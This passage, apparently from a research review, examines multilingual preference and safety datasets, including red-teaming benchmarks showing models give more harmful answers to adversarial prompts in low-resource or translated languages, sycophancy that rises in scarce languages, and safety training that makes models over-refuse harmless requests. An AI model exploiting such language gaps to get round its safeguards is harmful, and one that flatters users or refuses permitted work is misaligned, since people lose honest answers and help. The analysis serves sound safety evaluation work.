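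The comparison behind "to date" is also weak. Zhang and colleagues name OpenAssistant as the only other open multilingual dataset of human preferences they know of, but HelpSteer3-Preference and the LMArena release both came out in 2025, before the February 2026 version of their paper. "Largest" is easier to defend. The French website had more votes by then, but each of its votes compares two answers. Each choice in Community Alignment shows that one answer beat three others, so the dataset contains about 700,000 pairwise comparisons.

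### The five-country survey

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries. It matched them to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the US. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. Zhang and colleagues had prepared three of the answers. Two reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, and the third was balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

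Most of the prompts concerned Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-minded one 0. In all five countries, people's average scores centred near the balanced point, and every quadrant contained a substantial share of people.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell. GPT-4o judged 80% to 91% of the human-labelled answers correctly. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

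The survey probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two dimensions. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared answers, a quarter would still have scored below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a given dimension. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts, so they are less noisy. The main analysis also excluded every choice of the Llama answer, which may have made people look further from the models than they are. But the main finding holds, because random choices cannot explain why the models' scores cluster in one corner while people's centre on the middle.

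Even this sample does not represent India in every respect. Participants read the prompts in Hindi or English, so someone who reads only Tamil or Bengali could not take part, however closely the sample matched the population by age and region.

### Speakers, languages, countries and demographic groups

A dataset represents speakers if each language's share of the data is proportional to its number of speakers. It represents languages if it gives weight to the variety among them, however few people speak each one. These aims conflict. If a thousand comparisons were split between Hindi and Basque by number of speakers, Basque would get one or two, compared with 500 if they were split equally. None of the six datasets comes close to representing the world's languages, and most of their builders did not set out to do so.

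Representing countries requires people from each of them, whatever languages they use. PRISM covers more countries than any of the others, but only through people who speak English, who in Chile or Indonesia may want different things from the rest of the population. Representing demographic groups means matching the age, gender, ethnicity or education of a particular population. A dataset can match one country's population perfectly and include nobody from anywhere else.

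Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters. They drew small panels at random from their US sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. The models chosen by panels of 100 men suited the US sample as a whole less well than those chosen by mixed panels of 100.

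Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to serve the population as a whole slightly better than mixed panels, but they left non-white people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels. Even a perfect panel could not have pleased everyone, because the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four answers.

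Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, since random groups of 100 people also ranked the top ten models quite differently.

Who takes part also affects the prompts. Kirk and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as age, religion and birthplace predicted which topics people raised. They found a statistically significant link in 11% of tests, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A dataset that draws its prompts from one country will therefore contain that country's questions as well as its judgements.

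### Coverage that fails for single languages

A dataset can list a language but contain very little usable data for it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) documented this for data used to train and test models on harmful content. The paper examined 21 resources covering Hausa, Swahili or French, and assessed each language's part separately, 25 parts in all.

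UbuntuGuard is a set of safety policies and conversations in ten African languages. It treated Hausa and Swahili identically, using the same English source material and the same machine translation, and one native speaker of each language checked 20 samples. It set a minimum of 70 on an automatic score of translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30, but the Hausa policies scored 66.37 and were released anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the scoring method doesn't give all Hausa text low scores, although it could still be unreliable for formal documents.

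Other gaps appear only when someone opens the files. The paper on TukaBench, a set of safety-testing prompts, describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but its builders had released 300. Another team advertised 17,150 labelled tweets from Nigeria but never published them. Four Swahili datasets reuse the same pool of tweets, so adding up their sizes counts some text several times. None of the resources included labels for self-harm content in Hausa.

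Languages with fewer resources did not always have worse problems. Agreement between annotators was lowest for Swahili, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the two Hausa datasets that reported agreement had 0.66 and 0.75. Swahili had misinformation data written by its own speakers, because researchers had collected tweets about an election, while French had only translated misinformation data.

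Onuoha and colleagues had one person grade each part, covered only three languages, and found their sources through citations and targeted searches. They say they dropped the unpublished Nigerian tweets but still count them among the seven Hausa entries. These weaknesses affect their severity grades more than simple facts that anyone can check, such as 300 prompts instead of 986.

Preference data need the same check. The main agreement score that Wang and colleagues report for their multilingual data is high, at 0.857, but it covers all 13 languages together, and they calculated it after removing the comparisons with the most disagreement. Agreement could still be poor in Indonesian or Polish, which have fewer than 200 comparisons each. A table listing the number of comparisons, the origin of the prompts, the annotators' countries and the annotators' agreement for each language would show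 developers which languages the data can support.

### Why the datasets look like this

Dataset builders have good reasons for many of these choices. They can hire only the people they can find. Most of Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States live elsewhere in Europe and North America, and Kirk and colleagues could run studies only in countries with at least two eligible people available. Requiring English let them include dozens of countries in one month, which they could hardly have done with a separate version in every language.

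Quality is another constraint. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier datasets suffered because volunteers and crowdworkers had too little supervision, so they required annotators to be fluent for the multilingual prompts and to have relevant degrees for the scientific ones. Replacing people with a model would make data in rare languages cheaper, but GPT-4 reached only 86% accuracy on a standard test of preference judgements and tends to favour its own answers. With a fixed budget, thorough checks in 13 languages may be worth more than poor data in 50, which is a fair reason to use fewer languages but not to choose so many Romance ones.

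Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the reasoning of reward models in 12 languages. The participants often preferred the new model's reasoning, even in languages absent from its training data. A builder could also argue from this that wide coverage is unnecessary because training carries over between languages. But like the earlier results on transfer, this provides little evidence about questions whose best answer depends on local custom.

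The best argument for these datasets is that they reflect real use. Fewer than 6% of the prompts on the French website come from its list of suggestions, so the rest are things visitors wanted to ask. A company that trains on such data will probably improve the conversations its customers already have.

How people use chatbots depends on how well chatbots work for them. The non-English prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference date from before April 2023, when models were much weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues suspect that people asked for simpler things in these languages because they expected less of the models. Those who found the chatbot useless in their language presumably stopped using it and left no prompts. A developer who sets each language's share by past use will keep collecting the least data in the languages where models worked worst.

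One way to cover neglected languages is to pay for prompts in them, and another is to open more public websites. Termignon and colleagues have adapted their website to other languages since November 2025, and plan to publish data from new countries, starting with Denmark. Danish would not add a new language family, because the site already collects English, which is also Germanic. A Finnish or Estonian version would add one, and a Swahili version would add both a new family and a new macroarea.

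## Translated prompts, local prompts and the responses offered

Adding Swahili to a dataset does not guarantee that it will include questions Swahili speakers ask. If a developer wrote 1,000 prompts in English and translated them into 20 languages from 20 families, the dataset would be balanced by language even though every question came from one culture.

Developers often translate MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into other languages. According to *Global MMLU* (2024), 28% of its questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and 86.5% of the questions tagged with a culture concern Western culture. A Swahili translation keeps all of these questions. The five-country survey behind Community Alignment also began in English, and Zhang and colleagues had professional translators put its prompts and answers into the other four languages.

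### One request in three forms

Suppose an American developer wants Swahili comparisons from Tanzania and starts with the prompt "How much should I spend on a wedding gift for a coworker?"

- The translated prompt is the same question in Swahili. Nothing else changes, so the candidate responses may well mention dollars and gift registries.
- The localised prompt asks how much to spend on a wedding gift for a coworker in Dar es Salaam, and the answers are in Tanzanian shillings.
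- A locally written prompt might be "My coworker's wedding committee wants a bigger contribution than I can afford. What should I tell them?"

In Tanzania, committees often collect money from relatives, friends and coworkers to pay for a wedding. The localised prompt has the right city and currency but keeps the American assumption that a coworker's main expense is a gift. Replacing names and places would not have produced the question about the committee.

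Translated prompts are the easiest to compare. If Tanzanians and Americans choose different answers to the same question, the difference comes from the people or the language, not the topic. With locally written prompts, the developer can't tell whether Tanzanians disagree with each other more than Americans do or asked about more divisive topics. Localised prompts are comparable only if the replacements are equivalent, which someone has to judge.

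Some datasets mix these forms. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) has 500 prompts about South Asian matters such as caste, religion and local politics, including 125 harmless ones. The team wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages of the region. The topics are local, but each language has the same 500 prompts, so anything specific to Tamil speakers or Nepalis appears only if the team thought of it.

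Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a model's answers received the same safety label in all the languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Their conclusion that changing the language changes the judgement in nearly 90% of cases overstates this result. If each of a prompt's 12 language versions independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. Errors by the model that assigned the labels would lower the figure further.

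Even a good translation can change a prompt. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues scored how much less safe each prompt was in another language than in English. The average was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well-translated ones. But native speakers found that 5 of 12 prompts had shifted in tone despite a perfect translation, for example by sounding less threatening or more formal. For this reason, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test that combines text and images, used native speakers instead of machine translation and let them replace English expressions with local idioms.

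### What translated tests miss

Researchers have compared translated and local questions most thoroughly in tests of knowledge. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about local topics. They also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. For some languages, a model's scores on the translated and local questions differed by up to 22 points, but the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed.

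A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, but it is a poor guide to which languages need more work. A developer needs to know that when deciding where to collect preference data.

How much a translated test misses also depends on the subject. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages to see whether a model's score on translated MMLU helped predict its score on a test written in the local language, beyond what its size and general reading ability already predicted. The translated score explained another 13% of the variation between models on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but added nothing statistically significant for questions about Swedish people and events. The second test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format could be part of the reason.

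Translating local prompts into English also loses information. *CulturALL* (2026) reports that accuracy was about 8% lower when models received local questions in English translation, possibly because the original wording carried clues about the culture. The annotators for *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning problems, found that they could not reliably translate riddles, wordplay and puzzles about a language's grammar into English.

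All of these questions have correct answers, unlike most preference prompts. Even so, prompts asking for advice about weddings, money or religion are probably more like the questions about Sweden than like entrance exam questions.

### Varying the language and the setting separately

When a developer translates and localises a prompt at the same time, either step could change the model's answer. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the two steps more cleanly than any other study. Its benchmark, which Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute released in May 2026, contains 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Each task has an adversarial prompt, written to get harmful information out of a model, and a harmless prompt on a similar topic.

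For 670 of the tasks, the adversarial prompt refers to particular places or institutions. Lee and colleagues wrote four versions of each of these prompts, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). Native Korean speakers translated the prompts, replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, and translated the result back into English as a check. The other 565 tasks have no particular setting, so they have only two versions, one in English and one in Korean.

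Three language models judged each answer against up to seven yes-or-no questions about its content, with more weight on the most dangerous details. This gave a risk score from 0 to 100, where a refusal scores 0. If $S$ is a model's average risk score, the effect of the setting is

$$\Delta_{\text{setting}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(S_{\text{En,US}} - S_{\text{En,KR}}) + (S_{\text{Ko,US}} - S_{\text{Ko,KR}})\Big].$$

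Here is how that works for an invented model:

| Setting | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American | 40 | 28 |
| Korean | 34 | 29 |

Changing the setting from American to Korean lowers the score by 6 points in English and raises it by 1 in Korean, an average drop of 2.5 points. Changing the language from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 points in the American setting but by only 5 in the Korean one. A benchmark that only translated the American prompts would show only the 12-point drop.

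Lee and colleagues found that local settings made models safer across 14 models, contrary to what they expected. Korean wording lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The first figure comes from tasks with no particular setting and the second from tasks with one, so the ratio between them is rough. In English, all 14 models had lower risk scores with the Korean setting. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was about 7 points smaller in the Korean setting, much as in the invented example.

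The team then removed the tactics meant to get around a refusal, leaving plain requests of one or two sentences like those in older multilingual tests such as MultiJail. They measured how often a model complied with these requests. The table shows how much lower the compliance rate was in Korean than in English.

| Models | Adversarial prompts, risk score | Plain requests, compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
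| Five closed models | 4.0 points lower | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models | 13.7 points lower | 6.0 points higher |
| All 14, including four Korean models | about 10 points lower | 0.9 points lower |

Closed models, which only their developers can run, remained more cautious in Korean, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, became less cautious. Lee and colleagues convincingly attribute this reversal to how the adversarial prompts were developed. Their experts had refined the prompts by testing them on mostly American models, and a prompt tuned to English may become less effective when translated, even if its meaning is preserved. If so, open models seemed safe in Korean partly because the translated prompts were weaker.

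Greater caution was not always an improvement either. Models refused adversarial prompts about 7 points more often in Korean, but some also refused up to twice as many of the harmless prompts. Refusals do not account for the whole effect, because 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean when Lee and colleagues counted only substantive answers. Some models may write less detailed or less accurate answers in Korean, which would also lower the risk score, and none of the paper's four main checks tests for this.

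Two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, found that culturally adapted prompts made models less safe. Lee and colleagues point out that KSAFE-MM uses images and new questions about sensitive Korean history and society, whereas their own study replaced names and places in existing prompts. If that explains the different results, localised and locally written prompts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same country. All of this evidence concerns safety, not preferences, in one pair of languages.

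The design would work just as well for preference data. Korean annotators could judge harmless prompts in both languages and both settings, which would show whether they want different answers because the question is in Korean or because it is about Korea.

### Replacing names in 60 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, automated name replacement and extended it to 60 languages. A language model removes the words that make a request harmful, translates the remaining template, and fills the gaps with either generic terms or names from the local culture. It can also fill them with harmless terms to create a harmless version of each harmful prompt.

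Local names made most of the leading models slightly safer. The rate of harmful answers fell for five of seven models on one set of prompts and for six of seven on another, but it rose for two, an Apertus model and an Olmo model. When the wording was otherwise identical, generic and local versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that caused a failure in at least one version did so in both, and about a quarter did so only with local names.

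That quarter is the best argument for localising prompts, but it may be too high. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that many templates produced harmful answers with only some of their generic terms, and that testing one term per template missed roughly half of the vulnerable templates. Some failures that seem to need a local name might therefore have appeared with a different generic term.

Fluent speakers of 11 languages rated the automatically generated prompts as natural and culturally fitting, but agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. A developer who generates everyday local prompts this way for preference data should have local people check that they really are everyday.

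### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) examined the models' internals rather than their answers. The team took English questions that a model should decline and machine-translated them into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected these literal versions and then rewrote them to sound more natural in their communities, producing pairs of literal and localised prompts.

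As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, $r$, is the direction in which harmful English prompts move the model's internal state, and earlier work had linked this direction to refusals. They calculated the same difference, $d$, for each African language, and then the share of the English signal that it retains:

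$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r \cdot d}{r \cdot r} \times 100\%.$$

The share is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far in the English direction as English prompts do. It is 0% if they don't move it in that direction at all, and negative if they move it the opposite way. The table lists the literal version first, then the localised version.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
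|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. The localised version had a lower share than the literal one in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about 3 points. The directions for literal and localised prompts were almost identical, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models group the two versions together but connect neither to the English refusal mechanism, and that localisation has no uniform effect.

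The similarity is less informative than it looks because the researchers subtracted the same average for the harmless texts from both versions. Anything that sets the harmless texts apart therefore makes the two results more alike. The harmless texts also came from other datasets, such as a collection of English sentences with Twi translations, so $d$ partly measures the difference between those texts and the test questions.

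Many of the localisations were also slight. In one Swahili pair, the only change is a more colloquial word for "fake". In a Hausa pair, the localised version turned a question about American Indians into one about people from India born in America. The paper describes the model's answer, which was about India, as irrelevant or confused.

This study and the Korean one therefore tested different things under similar names. Lee and colleagues moved a scenario to another country, while Oppong and colleagues mostly made the wording more idiomatic. The African study is good evidence that more natural phrasing alone does not fix weak safety training in small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), but it provides little evidence about the effect of local subject matter.

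### Global and local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) examined whether local subject matter helps in training. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each one as a global or local harm. A global harm is one that people everywhere would recognise, such as encouraging suicide. A local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history to understand, such as a question implying that the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not go to school. About 34% of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English prompts were often local too, at 42%.

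The team then trained a small model in six of the languages on preference pairs built from global prompts, local prompts or both. The table shows how much the model's rate of harmful answers fell.

| Prompts used in training | Fall on local harms | Fall on global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Training on local harms worked best even against global harms. This may be partly luck, because the advantage was much smaller (69.5% versus 64.8% on global harms) when the team used ordinary fine-tuning on good answers instead of preference pairs. The safer conclusion is that training on local harms did not weaken protection against global ones.

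GPT-4 chose the preferred answers and also judged the results. Native speakers checked a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of prompt and judged 30.5% of them harmful, while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful. Both agreed that training had roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. The experiment shows that local prompts can be useful, but it did not collect local people's preferences between answers.

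### When every answer expresses the same values

Local prompts are not enough if the candidate responses still come from one culture. To make pairs for their general training data, Aakanksha and colleagues translated good English answers and had a multilingual model write alternatives directly in each language. GPT-4 judged the directly written answer better 56% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to recognise translated prose, which is useful but has little to do with what people value.

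More fundamentally, a comparison can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Take the user who is "struggling with a loss", and suppose that a reward model scores an answer as

$$r(x,y) = \theta z(y) + q(y),$$

where $z(y)$ is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, $\theta$ is how much the annotator values religious comfort, and $q(y)$ is everything else, such as clarity. What counts under the Bradley–Terry model is the gap between two scores:

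$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \theta\,[z(y_1) - z(y_2)] + q(y_1) - q(y_2).$$

If both answers are secular, the term with $\theta$ disappears. A devout annotator and an atheist who agree about clarity will then make the same choices, and no number of such comparisons would tell them apart. If only one answer is religious and the two are equally clear, an annotator with a $\theta$ of 1 picks the religious answer 73% of the time, compared with 27% for an annotator with a $\theta$ of −1.

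Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. Zhang and colleagues used this method on the everyday prompts from their survey. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values expressed.

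Drawing more answers is an inefficient way to fix this. If 15% of sets include at least one traditional answer and every answer has the same chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer, which is more than annotators would want to read.

### Negatively correlated sampling

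Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded one from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

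The team also tested whether this variety makes preferences easier to learn. For PRISM's opening prompts, they prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the Llama model. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition. They then trained models on its choices and measured how often the trained models' new answers beat the untrained model's on that value.

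The trained models won little more than half of the time, about chance, with either set of independent answers, and about 70% to 90% of the time with negatively correlated answers. One model asked for varied answers was therefore more useful than 21 models sampled separately.

GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, and it agreed with human labels on only 78% to 86% of a test set. Real annotators also follow a single preference less consistently. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference when the answers vary, but it doesn't show that people who hold traditional values would like the resulting model. A model's idea of a traditional answer may be a caricature, and an annotator in Brazil or India may pick it only because the others are worse.

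Still, the benefit does not require adding languages. People within each of the five countries differed so much on these two dimensions that a French dataset with varied answers could reveal more about these values than a ten-language dataset whose answers are all secular.

Community Alignment uses both remedies to some extent. In the first turn of each conversation, local annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. They wrote some of the opening prompts and all of the later ones, and the other opening prompts were prepared for them.

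Even four varied answers can leave out the one a person wants. In a smaller study before the survey, Zhang and colleagues let about 200 people in each country describe a different answer if none of the ones offered suited them. A preference dataset could include the same option. Annotators would take longer, but the developer would learn which answers people wanted that were missing from the model's responses.

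## Safety differences between languages and the transfer of safety training

Safety is easier to compare across languages than most preferences, because a request for help with a serious crime should get much the same answer everywhere. A team can give a model matched prompts in several languages and count the harmful answers in each. The difference in that count between another language and English is the cross-lingual safety gap. Developers have a reason to balance their safety data by language family if the gap varies by family, but they should balance by how much data each language has if the gap varies with that instead.

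### A smaller gap in the leading models

Early studies found large safety gaps between languages. In a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. The 2024 study that introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

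Lee and colleagues, who ran the Korean experiment on language and setting, also repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models. Across 81,900 answers, 24.5% of those in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) were unsafe, compared with 22.2% of those in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table shows the gap between the two groups for each model, in percentage points.

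| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Llama 3.1, EXAONE and Mistral account for the entire average gap. The other ten models average −0.2 points, meaning they were slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. They also say all 13 models were released in 2025 or 2026, although Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. The largest gap therefore belongs to one of the oldest models, which fits the idea that gaps have shrunk over time. However, Mistral Large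 3 also contributes to the average gap, and it is neither old nor small.

The overall difference is not statistically significant, with a reported p-value of 0.24. That p-value can't come from a simple test on all 81,900 answers, because a gap of 2.3 points between groups that large would be more than six standard errors from zero. The gap is probably real, but small on average. More than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in the high-resource languages, so a small gap does not mean that the models are safe.

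*AIR-BENCH LIVE* (Naphade, 2026), a benchmark based on government regulations, found a similar pattern. Its prompts are in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and an answer scores 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for evasion and 0 for full compliance. Seven of the 14 models averaged lower across the four languages than in English alone, three averaged higher and four averaged the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four. That average includes English, so it understates the gap, and Flash must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

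GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores only because filters on their providers' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores are not evidence about the models' own training. None of the four languages is low-resource, so the benchmark can't confirm the most important part of the MultiJail repeat.

Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card, 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The same limit applies to this result, because all seven languages have far more data than Javanese or Yoruba.

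### Where gaps remain

Several teams have found clear safety gaps between languages in smaller open models. Besides Lee and colleagues, three of them tested Llama 3.1 8B. Miao, Qiu and colleagues used MultiJail's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge (*Who Bridges Safety?*, 2026). Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani generated 1,400 harmful test prompts in each of 12 European languages (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026). Gaikwad ran 75 prompts in six languages on a laptop (*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, 2026).

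| Study | Comparison | Unsafe answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | English; Bengali and Swahili | 15%; 44% | 29 |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Six high-resource European languages; six with fewer resources | 2%; 18% | 16 |
| Gaikwad | English; Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog | 0%; 9% | 9 |

All four teams found that this model is less safe in languages with less data, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompts, the languages and the judge.

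Results for Gemma 2 9B conflict. Lee and colleagues found a gap of 0.7 points. On the same benchmark, Miao and colleagues found unsafe rates of 2.5% in English and 9.5% in Chinese, but 20.3% in Bengali and 14.6% in Swahili, a gap of about 11 points between the averages of the two pairs. Lee and colleagues averaged over more languages, but Italian, Vietnamese and Javanese would have to be very unusual to explain the difference. Different judges or settings are a more likely explanation. The near-zero gaps for the leading models therefore need a second measurement before anyone relies on them.

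Shah and colleagues measured sycophancy by giving models two fixed replies to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one not, and recording which the model rated as more probable, after adjusting for length. Because the models did not have to write anything, this avoided the common problem that they write badly in languages on which they have had little training. Agreement was 11 to 36 points more common in five languages that are almost absent from the usual training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in 19 high-resource languages. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M had almost no gap between the high-resource languages and a middle group of 14, which includes languages that their developers had targeted, but both were still much more sycophantic in the five scarcest languages.

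For Qwen 2.5, the gap was 19.8 points on dangerous topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral ones such as technology. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that safety training fails to give extra protection where it matters most. It could equally mean that the model is generally weaker in those languages and that safety training has little to do with the gap.

The most alarming recent figures for a leading company's model come from weak evidence. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. There were 14 prompts per language, so the difference between 35% and 55% is about three prompts. The English prompts were also much blunter than the others. A program identified refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal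 written in Yoruba as compliance.

### Comprehension, translation and judges

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help much with it, so weak comprehension can look like safety. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) therefore had native speakers judge harm and comprehension separately. They gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, gave harmful answers to 60% of the English prompts but understood only 28% of the Yoruba ones.

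If a harmful answer requires comprehension, the share of harmful answers is

$$h = c \times u,$$

where $c$ is the share of prompts the model understands and $u$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully. For Aya 101 in Yoruba, $h$ could not exceed 28%, less than half the English figure, even if the model helped with every request it understood. Improving a model's Yoruba raises $c$, so $h$ will rise too unless $u$ falls. A developer could then mistake an old weakness in the safety training for a new one.

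Gaikwad ran into the same problem with prompts about copyright. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so it would have looked safer in Yoruba. Gaikwad left those prompts out.

Bad translation can distort the gap in either direction, because it can remove a prompt's harmful meaning or obscure the words that would have led the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of well and badly translated prompts suggests that bad translation exaggerates the gap overall. The effect was slight in Gaikwad's small test, where keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

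Judging is a more serious problem, because most teams use a language model to decide which answers are harmful. Lee and colleagues compared panels of three judge models with human experts, using F1, a score that counts both missed harms and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.882 there but only 0.754 on the localised Korean prompts. They therefore chose a different panel for their main experiment, with scores between 0.783 and 0.864. Judges are probably worse in Swahili and Javanese, which have far less data than Korean.

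If a judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true unsafe rate $t$ produces a measured rate of

$$m = s\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers in high-resource languages but only 70% in low-resource ones, with 2% false alarms in both. Measured rates of 22.2% and 24.5% would then correspond to true rates of about 23% and 33%, so a real gap of ten points would appear as 2.3. Errors in the other direction could create a gap where none exists. Differences of two or three points are therefore too small to interpret unless native speakers check a sample of answers in each language.

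### Refusing harmless requests

A developer could close the safety gap by making a model refuse more in every language except English. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured what safety training costs people with harmless requests. They took four open models, compared each with a version that no longer refuses, and gave both versions harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-5-mini then picked the more helpful answer. The safety cost in language $L$ is

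$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{answer without safety training preferred} \mid L).$$

If GPT-5-mini picks the answer from the model without safety training 60% of the time in Korean and 50% in English, safety training puts Korean speakers at a disadvantage of 10 percentage points relative to English speakers. The study covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 300 prompts in each.

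Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, especially for Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. In many cases, people using those languages would get less protection as well as less help. In Chinese, the models gained almost as much safety as in English, but most still lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 32B lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there.

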